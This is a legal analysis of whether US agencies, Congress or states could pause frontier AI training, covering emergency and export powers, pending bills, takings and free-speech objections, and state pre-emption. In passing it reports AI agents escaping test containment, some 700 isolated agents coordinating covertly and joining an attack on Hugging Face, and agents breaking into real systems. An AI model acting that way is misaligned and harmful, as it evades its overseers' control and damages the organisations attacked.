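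The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president broader powers, including the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. To use them, he must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. Senator Sanders told the Senate in early December that AI development should count as a national emergency, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But declaring one would only let the president use powers that Congress has already written into law, each with its own limits.

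In February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 Act does not allow a president to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the power to "regulate" imports. The majority answered that taxing is a separate power, and that Congress would have granted it explicitly if it had meant to.

The ruling leaves some room for a training pause, because a pause is a prohibition and the Act mentions prohibitions. But the justices showed that they will hold a president to the words of the statute even in a declared emergency, and a pause might not meet its other requirements. The Act covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The government might meet that requirement, because some AI companies have foreign investors and courts have read "interest" broadly. It would have more difficulty showing that the threat is foreign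 if its main evidence was that American companies' agents had broken out of American test systems.

The Act also forbids the president to use it to restrict the flow of informational materials, even indirectly. In 2020 two federal judges relied mainly on that exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. An AI company would probably argue that a model's output, and perhaps the model itself, falls under the exception.

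### Allocating computing power under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might use it to reserve data-centre capacity for other work, which would leave developers with less for training.

In 1942, under a wartime law with similar wording, the War Production Board closed most American gold mines to free workers and machinery for other mines. This is only a partial precedent for pausing AI training, because the Board wanted to use the workers and machinery elsewhere, while a government that left the chips idle would be using a law about supply to prevent production. The 1950 Act also restricts control of the general civilian market to scarce materials that are essential to national defence.

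The Act is more useful for finding out what companies are doing. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used its information-gathering provisions to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A government planning a pause could use the same provisions to learn who was training what and build an administrative record before stopping anyone.

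### What Executive Order 14409 rules out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about a week before the Anthropic directive. The order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Under section 3(c), as quoted by Perez, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The order's firmest enforcement provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

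An executive order cannot cancel a power that Congress has given an agency, and the disclaimer covers only one section of the order. The administration evidently felt free to restrict Anthropic a week later, and any president could revoke the order. But while the order stands, an agency could not cite it as authority for a pause, and would have to explain why it was imposing something close to the mandatory approval that the president had declined to authorise.

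### Whether an agency pause would survive

Suppose that after another escape the Commerce Department ordered all US developers to stop training their most capable models for six months. The department would rely on the incidents of 2026 to justify the order.

The government would probably lose a challenge to its authority to pause training. Its best argument is that the export and emergency laws deliberately leave national-security judgments to the executive, and that Congress could not have described a model able to attack foreign and domestic computers when it passed those laws in 1977 and 2018. The developers would reply that neither law mentions training, and that under the major questions doctrine, general wording does not give an agency the power to halt a leading industry. They could also point to the bills now before Congress, because judges sometimes treat a proposal to grant a power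 as a sign that the agency lacks it.

The government would have stronger evidence than the Interior Department had in 2010, when it halted 33 wells after an accident at one. By autumn 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into real organisations' systems. Perez writes that in the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's agents escaped again in September. The heads of four leading developers had agreed that the industry should slow down, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The government could argue that all these companies train agents in similar ways and that their agents have the same weaknesses.

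Google, Meta and xAI would answer that the best-documented break-ins happened at other companies. They could add that the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three cases occurred while the companies were testing models, so a halt to training would not have prevented them. OpenAI's September incident did happen during a training run, but that run was reinforcement learning with access to tools. A chief executive's support for slower development is even weaker evidence, because he can think the field is moving too fast without believing that his own company's containment has failed. The record would support a halt to tool-using reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Anthropic much better than a halt to pretraining everywhere.

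Officials would also have to put their evidence in writing. If a court could review the reasons for a six-month pause, it would be unlikely to accept a verbal account like the one officials gave Anthropic in June, although they could show classified material to the judge in private.

The department could order something narrower than a general halt. It could require developers to disconnect training systems from the internet or install independent monitors, or it could stop only the company that had the latest accident. OpenAI took the first of these steps itself. The government's best reply is that OpenAI had tightened its isolation in August and agents still got out in September, first by accident and then in the company's own attack tests, so it is reasonable to doubt that a developer can isolate its agents reliably. A judge might still ask why the department had not tried isolation with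 outside inspectors first.

The companies' own pauses lasted from days to several weeks, so the government would find it hard to justify a six-month pause without a schedule of its own. Senator Josh Hawley's bill S. 2938, for instance, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced models (Congress Docket). Six months would look much less arbitrary if officials could show that they needed 90 days to build the tests and another 90 to run them at each company. A 30-day order, renewable if the evidence supported it, would be easier to defend.

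These arguments about evidence, alternatives and duration matter less if the department acts under the Export Control Reform Act, because actions under that Act are exempt from ordinary court review. The government can therefore use this power, which courts review lightly but which hardly covers training, or claim broader powers and face full review. Constitutional objections would remain in either case.

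If an AI agent had escaped, a temporary order requiring one company to stop training that involves tool use could probably pass the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The order would still need a statute authorizing it.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would halt

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would provide the authority directly, because Congress itself would impose the pause. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start immediately. Individuals who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to their announcement in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

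The bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low by current standards. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each carrying out 400 trillion useful operations a second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach the threshold in about three days. Hawley's bill sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, which the same data centre would reach in about a month.

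The House bill's ban on modifying systems above the threshold could also prevent useful repairs. A developer that discovered a new way around its model's safeguards might be unable to retrain the model to resist it, unless the final text made an exception. The developer could probably still train a small separate filter, as Anthropic did in June.

Better training methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding a fixed compute threshold, so the threshold restrains capabilities less the longer the pause lasts.

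Congress would not have to justify the threshold as an agency would, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress. Developers could still challenge the law's constitutionality or dispute what it covers.

The permanent ban would continue after the pause, so its wording matters. An early summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version they announced in September applies to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Under the earlier wording, some developers' existing models might already have been illegal when the pause ended.

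### How a president could misuse the end condition

The bill would end the pause once the department is fully staffed and its rules are in place, which depends almost entirely on the executive branch. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

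A president who opposed the pause could try to end it quickly. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Such a president could fill the department with people who agreed and have them issue a few pages of permissive rules, which would appear to meet the condition. People who thought the rules too weak would struggle to show the specific injury needed to sue.

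He could also decline to enforce the law. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times while he arranged a sale. TikTok stayed available for nearly all of that year. AI developers might be more cautious about relying on such an instruction, because a later government could still prosecute them and the penalty includes prison.

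Delay in appointing a secretary would instead prolong the halt. The Senate has to confirm a cabinet secretary, so the president could cause a delay by nominating nobody, and a group of senators could do so by blocking the nominee. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, Republican senators refused to confirm any director unless Congress changed the bureau's structure, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. If that happened to the AI department, advanced training could remain illegal for years without anyone having decided that it should. A court can sometimes order an agency to issue an overdue rule, as one ordered the Interior Department to decide on drilling permits, but it can't order the president to nominate a secretary.

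Once the department existed, a hostile government could approve some companies and stall others. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives developers reason to worry about this. For example, a president could demand military access to a model and let the department delay its review of the developer's plans until the company agreed.

The sponsors could reduce these risks by setting a deadline for the rules, listing what the rules must contain, and naming an official outside the president's direct control to certify that the department is ready. But the Supreme Court has been making it easier for presidents to remove such officials, so the certifying official might not stay independent.

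Sanders also introduced a bill in March, S. 4214, that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted legislation to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). A president could not end the halt by issuing weak rules, and if he vetoed the legislation, the halt would continue. That might give an industry that wanted to build a strong reason to support regulation.

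### Bills that would let officials order a halt

Other members of Congress have proposed narrower powers.

| Proposal | Main power or duty | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order the shutdown of dangerous systems | Unclear for a model still in training |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts | A testing body could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
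| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before release | Indirect |
| S. 2938 (Hawley) | Developers would have to take part in federal testing before deployment | Indirect |
| FRONTIER Act (as reworked) | Developers would report incidents and undergo audits | Audits where AI systems help build new models |

Members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face attack. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, it would cover systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". Because this trigger depends on what a system could do, officials could act before an accident. But almost every order would be open to dispute, because people disagree about which current models could cause a catastrophe. A shutdown order is well suited to stopping an agent that is attacking something, but it would be a clumsy way to pause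 a whole industry.

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to the FAA's power to ground aircraft. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. An emergency power of this kind would answer the main objection to an agency pause, which is that Congress never authorised one. The Commerce Secretary would still have to justify each order, which would be easier if it covered one company rather than all of them. The speed limit would be harder to apply. Officials would need a measure of capability that developers could not manipulate, and would have to predict how capable a model would be before its training finished.

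The MONITOR Act and Hawley's bill would control when a model reaches customers. Companies might delay a release but continue to train and use the model internally. Hawley's bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Congress.wiki. That would hurt a small developer but might be tolerable for one with billions of dollars in revenue. Neither bill would do much about the incidents of 2026, which mostly involved models that companies were testing or training.

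The FRONTIER Act would mainly produce information. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was adding wider incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Incident reports could provide the evidence about individual companies that a later halt would need, though they would not stop any training themselves.

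Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business executives, has also called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. As of early December, members of Congress had not agreed on which ideas belonged in a final law, according to the Associated Press.

### The votes needed to override a veto

None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Unfinished bills then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Congress will be friendlier to the bills because Democrats won at least 259 House seats in the November elections, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate.

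That is enough to pass a pause in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, opponents could block it unless 60 members voted to end debate, so supporters would need four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. If Trump vetoed the bill, two thirds of the members voting in each chamber would have to vote to override him.

| Chamber | Votes to override if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
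|---|---|---|---|
| House | 290 | at least 259 | up to 31 |
| Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These are minimum figures, because they assume that no Democrat votes against the bill. Supporters would need about a quarter of the Republican senators to defy a president of their own party. That seems out of reach for a general pause on training unless Republican opinion changes. A power to halt one company after a serious incident would have a better chance, since Republicans have already sponsored or cosponsored bills of that kind.

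Supporters could also attach a pause to a bill that Congress has to pass, which is how Congress restricted offshore drilling for 26 years. The annual defence authorisation is an obvious choice. Members of both parties were already trying to add chip export controls to the 2027 version, and the only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of a defence authorisation, in January 2021. But that bill had passed with large majorities of both parties. A training pause could lose a defence bill much of that support, so the legislators leading the bill would have good reason to drop the pause before a final vote.

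## Property and free-speech objections to a training pause

If Congress itself imposed a training pause, developers could not challenge its reasons as they could an agency's, and would have to rely on the Constitution. They would most likely argue that the pause takes their property without payment and that it restricts their speech. A successful speech claim could end the pause, while a successful property claim would normally leave it in place and get the company compensation.

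### When a restriction becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". A government that seizes or occupies property nearly always has to pay, even if it does so only temporarily. In 1922 the Supreme Court said that a regulation that only limits what owners may do with their property is a taking if it goes "too far", but the Court has never given a formula for how far that is.

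In *Penn Central* (1978), the owners of Grand Central Terminal in New York wanted to build an office tower above the station, and the city refused permission. The Court ruled for the city after considering the economic effect on the owners, how far the city had interfered with their reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. "Investment-backed expectations" means the uses that owners could reasonably count on when they spent their money. The Court also insisted on looking at the property as a whole, which included the working station the owners still had as well as the space above it that they had lost the use of.

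Courts skip this weighing in the rare case where a rule leaves land with no economically beneficial use. In *Lucas* (1992), a man had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina before a new law stopped him from building on them. The Court held that such a rule is a taking unless property law already prohibited the uses it bans.

In *First English* (1987), the Supreme Court held that if a restriction amounts to a taking, the government owes compensation for the time the restriction was in force, even if it has since been repealed. The case arose after a flood destroyed a church's camp and Los Angeles County temporarily banned building in the area. The justices did not decide whether the county's ban was a taking, and the California courts later ruled that it wasn't.

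### The building pauses at Lake Tahoe

Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, was losing its clarity because rain washed nutrients off new roads and buildings into the water, where they fed algae. From August 1981 to April 1984, a regional agency used two successive pauses, totaling 32 months, to halt nearly all construction on the most sensitive land while it wrote a development plan. About 400 owners of vacant lots joined a lawsuit for compensation, arguing that any temporary loss of all economic use was automatically a taking.

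Justice John Paul Stevens rejected this argument for a 6–3 majority in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). He reasoned that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends. He added that if courts treated the 32 months as a separate piece of property, every delayed building permit would be a taking. He also worried that agencies that had to pay owners for planning delays would rush their decisions, and that owners would hurry to build before the new rules took effect. This reasoning would help Congress defend a training pause meant to last until a new department had written its safety rules.

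The ruling does not protect every pause. Stevens wrote that a pause of more than a year perhaps "should be viewed with special skepticism", although the trial judge had found 32 months reasonable at Lake Tahoe. He listed state laws that cap such building pauses at between six months in Colorado and three years in Michigan. He acknowledged that the owners might have won under the *Penn Central* factors, but they had not appealed the trial judge's ruling against them on that point. The Court also did not consider their argument about "rolling" pauses, in which an authority replaces one halt with another. That argument would matter if Congress kept renewing a six-month training pause.

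Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, said the ban had lasted nearly six years, not 32 months, because a court order against the agency's 1984 plan had kept the lots empty until 1987. The government would have to pay for a six-year lease on the land, and he thought it should also pay for making the land useless for that long. He saw little value in distinguishing temporary bans from permanent ones, since the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. But he accepted that short building pauses were a familiar part of state law, so even his approach would probably not require compensation for a six-month pause.

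### The fuel plant that never opened

The closest precedent for halting a technology is a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, built to reprocess used reactor fuel by recovering its uranium and plutonium. Its owner, Allied-General Nuclear Services, began construction in 1971 with the government's encouragement. Plutonium can be used in bombs, and in 1974 India tested one made with plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. That December, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped considering the plant's application for an operating licence.

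The owners first challenged the halt and lost, though the appeals court said they could return to court if it lasted an unreasonable time. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the owners never asked the Commission to resume work on their application and instead sued for $500 million.

The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in claims against the US government, rejected the claim in February 1988. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* (1988), the court gave two independent reasons: owners have no right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and Allied-General had built the plant knowing that the Commission could refuse a licence on national-security grounds. In 1971 the Commission had let construction continue at the owners' "own risk". Officials had urged the company to build but had never promised it a licence. The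 brief gives only the government's side, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the owners' appeal.

The argument about danger would help a government defend an AI pause. The brief supports it with an 1887 ruling against Kansas brewers whose product the state had banned, and with the litigation over gold mines that the War Production Board closed in 1942. The mine owners also sought compensation, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1958. But *Lucas* has since weakened the argument. If a restriction leaves land with no value, a legislature can no longer avoid paying compensation just by declaring the restricted use harmful.

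The argument about a known risk fits AI less well, because developers did not need a federal licence to train models when they bought their chips. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, a Claims Court ruling that the Federal Circuit affirmed, Judge Yannello contrasted Barnwell with a mining company that had bought its land before the rules that stopped it from mining. An appeals court had seen a strong possibility of a taking in the mining company's case. An AI developer would say that it resembles the mining company. The government could answer that developers had warning of a pause, citing the Tahoe trial judge's finding that almost everyone around the lake knew by the late 1970s that a crackdown was coming. By the end of 2026, members of Congress had introduced a bill to pause training, and several developers' chief executives had endorsed slower development. A company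 that bought its chips in 2023 would therefore have a better claim than one that ordered them in 2027.

Yannello also assumed that a company suing for compensation accepts that the halt was lawful. He told the owners to use the ordinary route for challenging agency decisions if they thought it was unlawful. The rule may be less strict now. In 2024 the Federal Circuit let landlords seek compensation for the CDC's eviction moratorium, although the Supreme Court had concluded that the CDC probably had no power to impose it. But the landlords argued that the order had forced them to let non-paying tenants occupy their buildings, whereas a training pause would not force a company to let anyone occupy its data centre.

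Suppliers have even weaker claims. NL Industries had built a costly fleet to carry used fuel to Barnwell, which the halt made useless. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States*, Nichols (1988) agreed with the trial judge that losing a customer is not a taking. A chip maker whose orders fell during a training pause would be in a similar position, even if a court gave it standing to challenge the pause.

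### A worked example

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips that cost $4 billion and will be useful for five years. It trains models on half of them and runs its existing products on the other half. It has also spent $500 million on a training run that is half finished when Congress orders a pause. The table shows how much value the chips would lose while idle, assuming they lose value evenly over the five years.

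| Chips the company cannot use | Pause of six months | Pause of three years |
|---|---|---|
| The half used for training | $200 million (5% of the cost of all the chips) | $1.2 billion (30%) |
| All of them | $400 million (10%) | $2.4 billion (60%) |

A six-month pause that covers only training would have a modest economic effect. The $200 million estimate is too high, because the company could use its training chips to serve more customers or rent them out. It could also save the unfinished model and resume training later. Even if the run became worthless, the total loss would be $700 million, or about 16 percent of what the company had spent on the chips and the run. Courts have tolerated far greater percentage losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that, according to one owner, cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

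The company would almost certainly lose. Its expectations would count somewhat in its favour, since training was legal and unlicensed when it invested, but it could hardly have expected Congress never to delay a technology whose makers publicly called it dangerous. The character of the pause favours the government, because the pause aims to prevent harm, gives the government no use of the chips, and restrains every developer, including the company's competitors.

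A three-year pause is harder to defend, partly because chips age much faster than land. The lots at Lake Tahoe were still building lots after 32 months, but a three-year pause would use up three years of a chip's five-year life. The unfinished model would probably be obsolete, and many of the people who knew how to complete it might have left. The company might well lose its case anyway, because it would still have its products. The court would probably look closely at why the government needed so long, and a department that had never finished its safety rules would struggle to justify the delay.

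The government's position is weakest if the law bans all use of the company's chips, because the danger of training doesn't justify stopping harmless work too. The loss from a six-month ban is still probably too small to support a property claim. After three years, the loss is 60 percent of the purchase price, and the remaining value may be close to nothing because newer chips have overtaken the old ones.

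The company would then claim automatic compensation under *Lucas*. But *Lucas* concerned land, and the Court warned in the same opinion that people who own commercial goods should know that a new regulation may make them worthless. In 1979 it had found no taking when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers that people already owned. A judge would therefore probably apply the *Penn Central* factors, under which the company would have a reasonable chance. If officials took over the idle chips for their own work, the government would almost certainly have to pay for them, as it had to for a coal mine it seized during the Second World War.

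Even a strong claim would take years to resolve. The Barnwell owners lost their appeal more than ten years after the halt began, and Germany's nuclear operators reached their settlement ten years after Fukushima.

### Whether training a model is speech

Courts usually uphold economic regulation if it has any rational basis, but they examine restrictions on speech much more closely. Developers therefore have a reason to challenge a training pause under the First Amendment. They could argue that computer code can be speech and that training a model is a way of making speech, so a pause burdens speech.

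The claim that code is speech has good support. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and required a licence to publish it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules so that he could publish an encryption program he had written, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. The judges said that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about source code in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor. It added that judges should consider what a program can do when they assess the government's reasons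 for regulating it.

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish text that other people could read. A law that stopped AI researchers from publishing their training code would raise the same issue, but a pause would stop companies from running the code. Running it produces a model's weights, billions of numbers that nobody reads as a statement of ideas. Developers could reply that people also use cameras and printing presses to produce speech, and that engineers choose the data and decide how a model should answer.

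Courts have not settled whether even a finished model's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering, based his objection on the right to receive information instead. He was responding to a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, he argues that the First Amendment protects people who receive information online. If a company gathers data without breaking copyright law or a contract, he sees a "good (though untested)" argument that it has a right to train on that data. But a pause would still let the company keep and read all its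 data, and a right to receive information does not include a right to carry out every activity that uses it.

Developers have better support for the idea that a law can burden speech by restricting what speakers need to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, partly because an exemption meant that only a handful of large newspapers paid it. A developer could compare computing power to ink, and a compute threshold to that exemption. But the comparison works only if training counts as speech, as newspaper publishing undoubtedly did.

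### What the courts have said in xAI's case

The closest current case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether any of it is copyrighted. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague.

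In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California refused xAI a preliminary injunction against the state's AI training disclosure law. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treats the summaries the law requires as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models. California therefore had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was not more extensive than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but did not think it likely.

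He also declined to infer a political motive from the arguments of a labour organisation that supported the law and had complained of biased data. He looked at the statute's wording, which did not attempt to control what models say. A judge who took the same approach to a training pause would give little weight to its sponsors' speeches against AI companies.

xAI's property claim failed at this stage for lack of evidence. Mondaq reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's account of its own data too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. Similarly, none of the Tahoe owners had shown how much value a particular lot had lost.

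The vagueness ruling could matter for a pause with criminal penalties, since courts expect criminal laws to be especially clear. Bernal thought the list of topics made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is clearer still, but a ban on "superintelligence" would be easier to challenge as vague.

A Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, the judges seemed sceptical and cited recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November.

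The case is only indirect evidence about a pause, because the speech in dispute is the summary that California makes companies write. Bernal did not have to decide whether training is itself speech. A broad ruling for xAI could still make a later pause harder to justify. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, and that lawyers fear applying it could threaten many other disclosure laws. Those laws could supply the incident reports a government would need before halting training. One of the lawyers, Ben Rashkovich, works for an organisation that filed a brief against xAI, and he expects California to win.

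### If a pause regulates conduct

The government would reply that training is conduct, like running a chemical plant, and that a pause affects speech only incidentally. If a judge agreed completely, the First Amendment would hardly matter. In 1986, for example, the Supreme Court applied no special test for speech when it let New York close a bookshop because customers used it for prostitution.

A more cautious judge might assume that training has some connection with speech and apply intermediate scrutiny. The usual test comes from a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. A law survives if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. Later rulings clarified that the government does not have to choose the least restrictive measure available.

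The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. About 170 million Americans used TikTok to post and watch videos, which is more obviously connected to speech than a training run is. A pause would also leave existing chatbots available. But TikTok's owner could have avoided the ban by selling the app, while a developer under a pause could only wait or train smaller models.

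Preventing AI agents from breaking into computers is clearly an important interest, but the government would have to show that the danger is real and that a pause would reduce it. To that extent, a speech claim would make Congress's reasons matter again, although judges defer more to Congress's predictions than to an agency's. The developers could point out, as they could against an agency, that the Hugging Face attack happened during testing rather than training.

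A compute threshold would help the government show that it isn't trying to suppress ideas, because the number of operations used in training doesn't depend on what the model outputs. If Congress instead paused training only for models that could write persuasive political messages, the law would depend on content and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

The developers' best argument under intermediate scrutiny would be that the pause stops too much. A six-month halt to reinforcement learning with internet access would be fairly easy to defend. The Sanders–Casar bill would be harder to defend because it has no end date and bans fine-tuning. For example, it could stop a company from adapting an existing model to translate a rare language, which has little to do with the risk of agents escaping.

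The bill's later approval system may be more vulnerable to a speech claim than the pause itself. The judges who sided with Bernstein objected to giving officials open-ended power to decide who may publish. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required prompt decisions and quick access to a judge. If courts treated models as speech, a system that let a department delay their release indefinitely would probably fail that standard. Congress could reduce the risk by setting clear criteria for approval and a deadline for each decision.

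### Whether a pause on a few companies is a punishment

Only a few companies can afford training runs large enough for a pause to matter, so one of them might argue that the pause is a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing such laws.

The claim that a training pause is a bill of attainder is weak, because a compute threshold applies to anyone who crosses it and a company can avoid the restriction by training smaller models. Even a law that names its target is not an attainder if it serves a purpose other than punishment. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that applied only to former President Nixon's papers and recordings. The D.C. Circuit later rejected attainder claims from TikTok and from Kaspersky, a Russian software company whose products Congress had banned from federal computers.

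The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar proposal does not change this, as long as a company first gets a trial on whether it broke the law. A statute that halted OpenAI by name because of the Hugging Face attack would be riskier, especially if its sponsors said the company deserved it.

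## State laws and lawsuits that seek to stop AI development

A state that paused AI training would face the same objections about property and speech as Congress. It would also face the objection of pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. State law usually overrides a city's rules in the same way. Some statutes expressly displace other rules. When a statute does not address the question, judges ask whether lawmakers meant to leave no room for other rules on the subject, or whether the lower rule obstructs the higher one.

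### A reactor pause that survived

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two electricity companies sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act left the matter to the federal government.

The Supreme Court ruled for California in *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), although it accepted much of the companies' argument. It held that Congress had reserved radiation safety for federal regulators, so a state could not halt reactor construction because it thought reactors were dangerous. States could still judge whether they needed a new plant and what it would cost. California argued that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become very expensive to run or have to close. The justices accepted this economic purpose. They saw little point in looking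 for a hidden safety motive, since legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and a state could refuse new reactors on economic grounds anyway.

The pause was still in force four decades later because the country had no permanent repository. Judges have been less willing to accept other states' stated reasons. Vermont also cited economic reasons when it gave its legislature a veto over the continued operation of the Vermont Yankee reactor. In 2013 a federal appeals court concluded from the legislative record that lawmakers had really been worried about radiation, and it ruled against the state.

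### A fracking pause that fell

In November 2013 voters in Fort Collins, Colorado, approved a five-year pause on fracking while the city studied its effects on health and property values. An industry association sued, and a trial judge struck the pause down the following August.

In *City of Fort Collins v. Colorado Oil and Gas Association* (2016), Colorado's supreme court struck down the city's five-year pause on fracking. The state already had detailed rules on fracking, and the pause would have made them pointless within the city until 2018. The city stressed that its pause was temporary, but the court found that five years was long enough to obstruct the state's interest in developing its oil and gas. In 2019, after the pause would have expired, the legislature gave local governments more control over drilling.

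### What could displace a state pause on training

Congress has passed no general AI statute, so a developer would struggle to show that federal law overrides a state's pause on training. The state could also justify the pause on safety grounds, which California could not do for nuclear reactors.

President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws by other means. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. Because the order can't pre-empt state laws by itself, he also called for a bill that would. Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

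A city's pause would be harder to defend in court than a state's. California's 2025 law on frontier AI overrides new local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risks. If San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, paused training because of those risks, it would probably lose in court, as Fort Collins did.

Developers could also invoke the Constitution's commerce clause. Courts have long read it as barring states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. But the Supreme Court narrowed this argument in 2023, when it held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. It let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

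A pause on training inside the state would therefore have a reasonable chance in court if it applied equally to every company. It might achieve little, since a developer could move the work to a data centre in Texas. California could try to stop companies based there from training anywhere, but it would then be regulating conduct in other states directly, which is much harder to defend. A ban on selling models trained elsewhere during the pause would be closer to the pork law. Californians would bear part of the burden, because they would lose access to new models while training continued.

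### Colorado's law on hold

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and housing. It does not restrict training, but it shows how a state law can stop operating before a judge decides whether it is valid.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the company argued that the Act violated the commerce clause as well as its rights to free speech, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. Colorado then agreed with xAI to put enforcement on hold, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the arrangement on 27 April, two months before the law was due to take effect.

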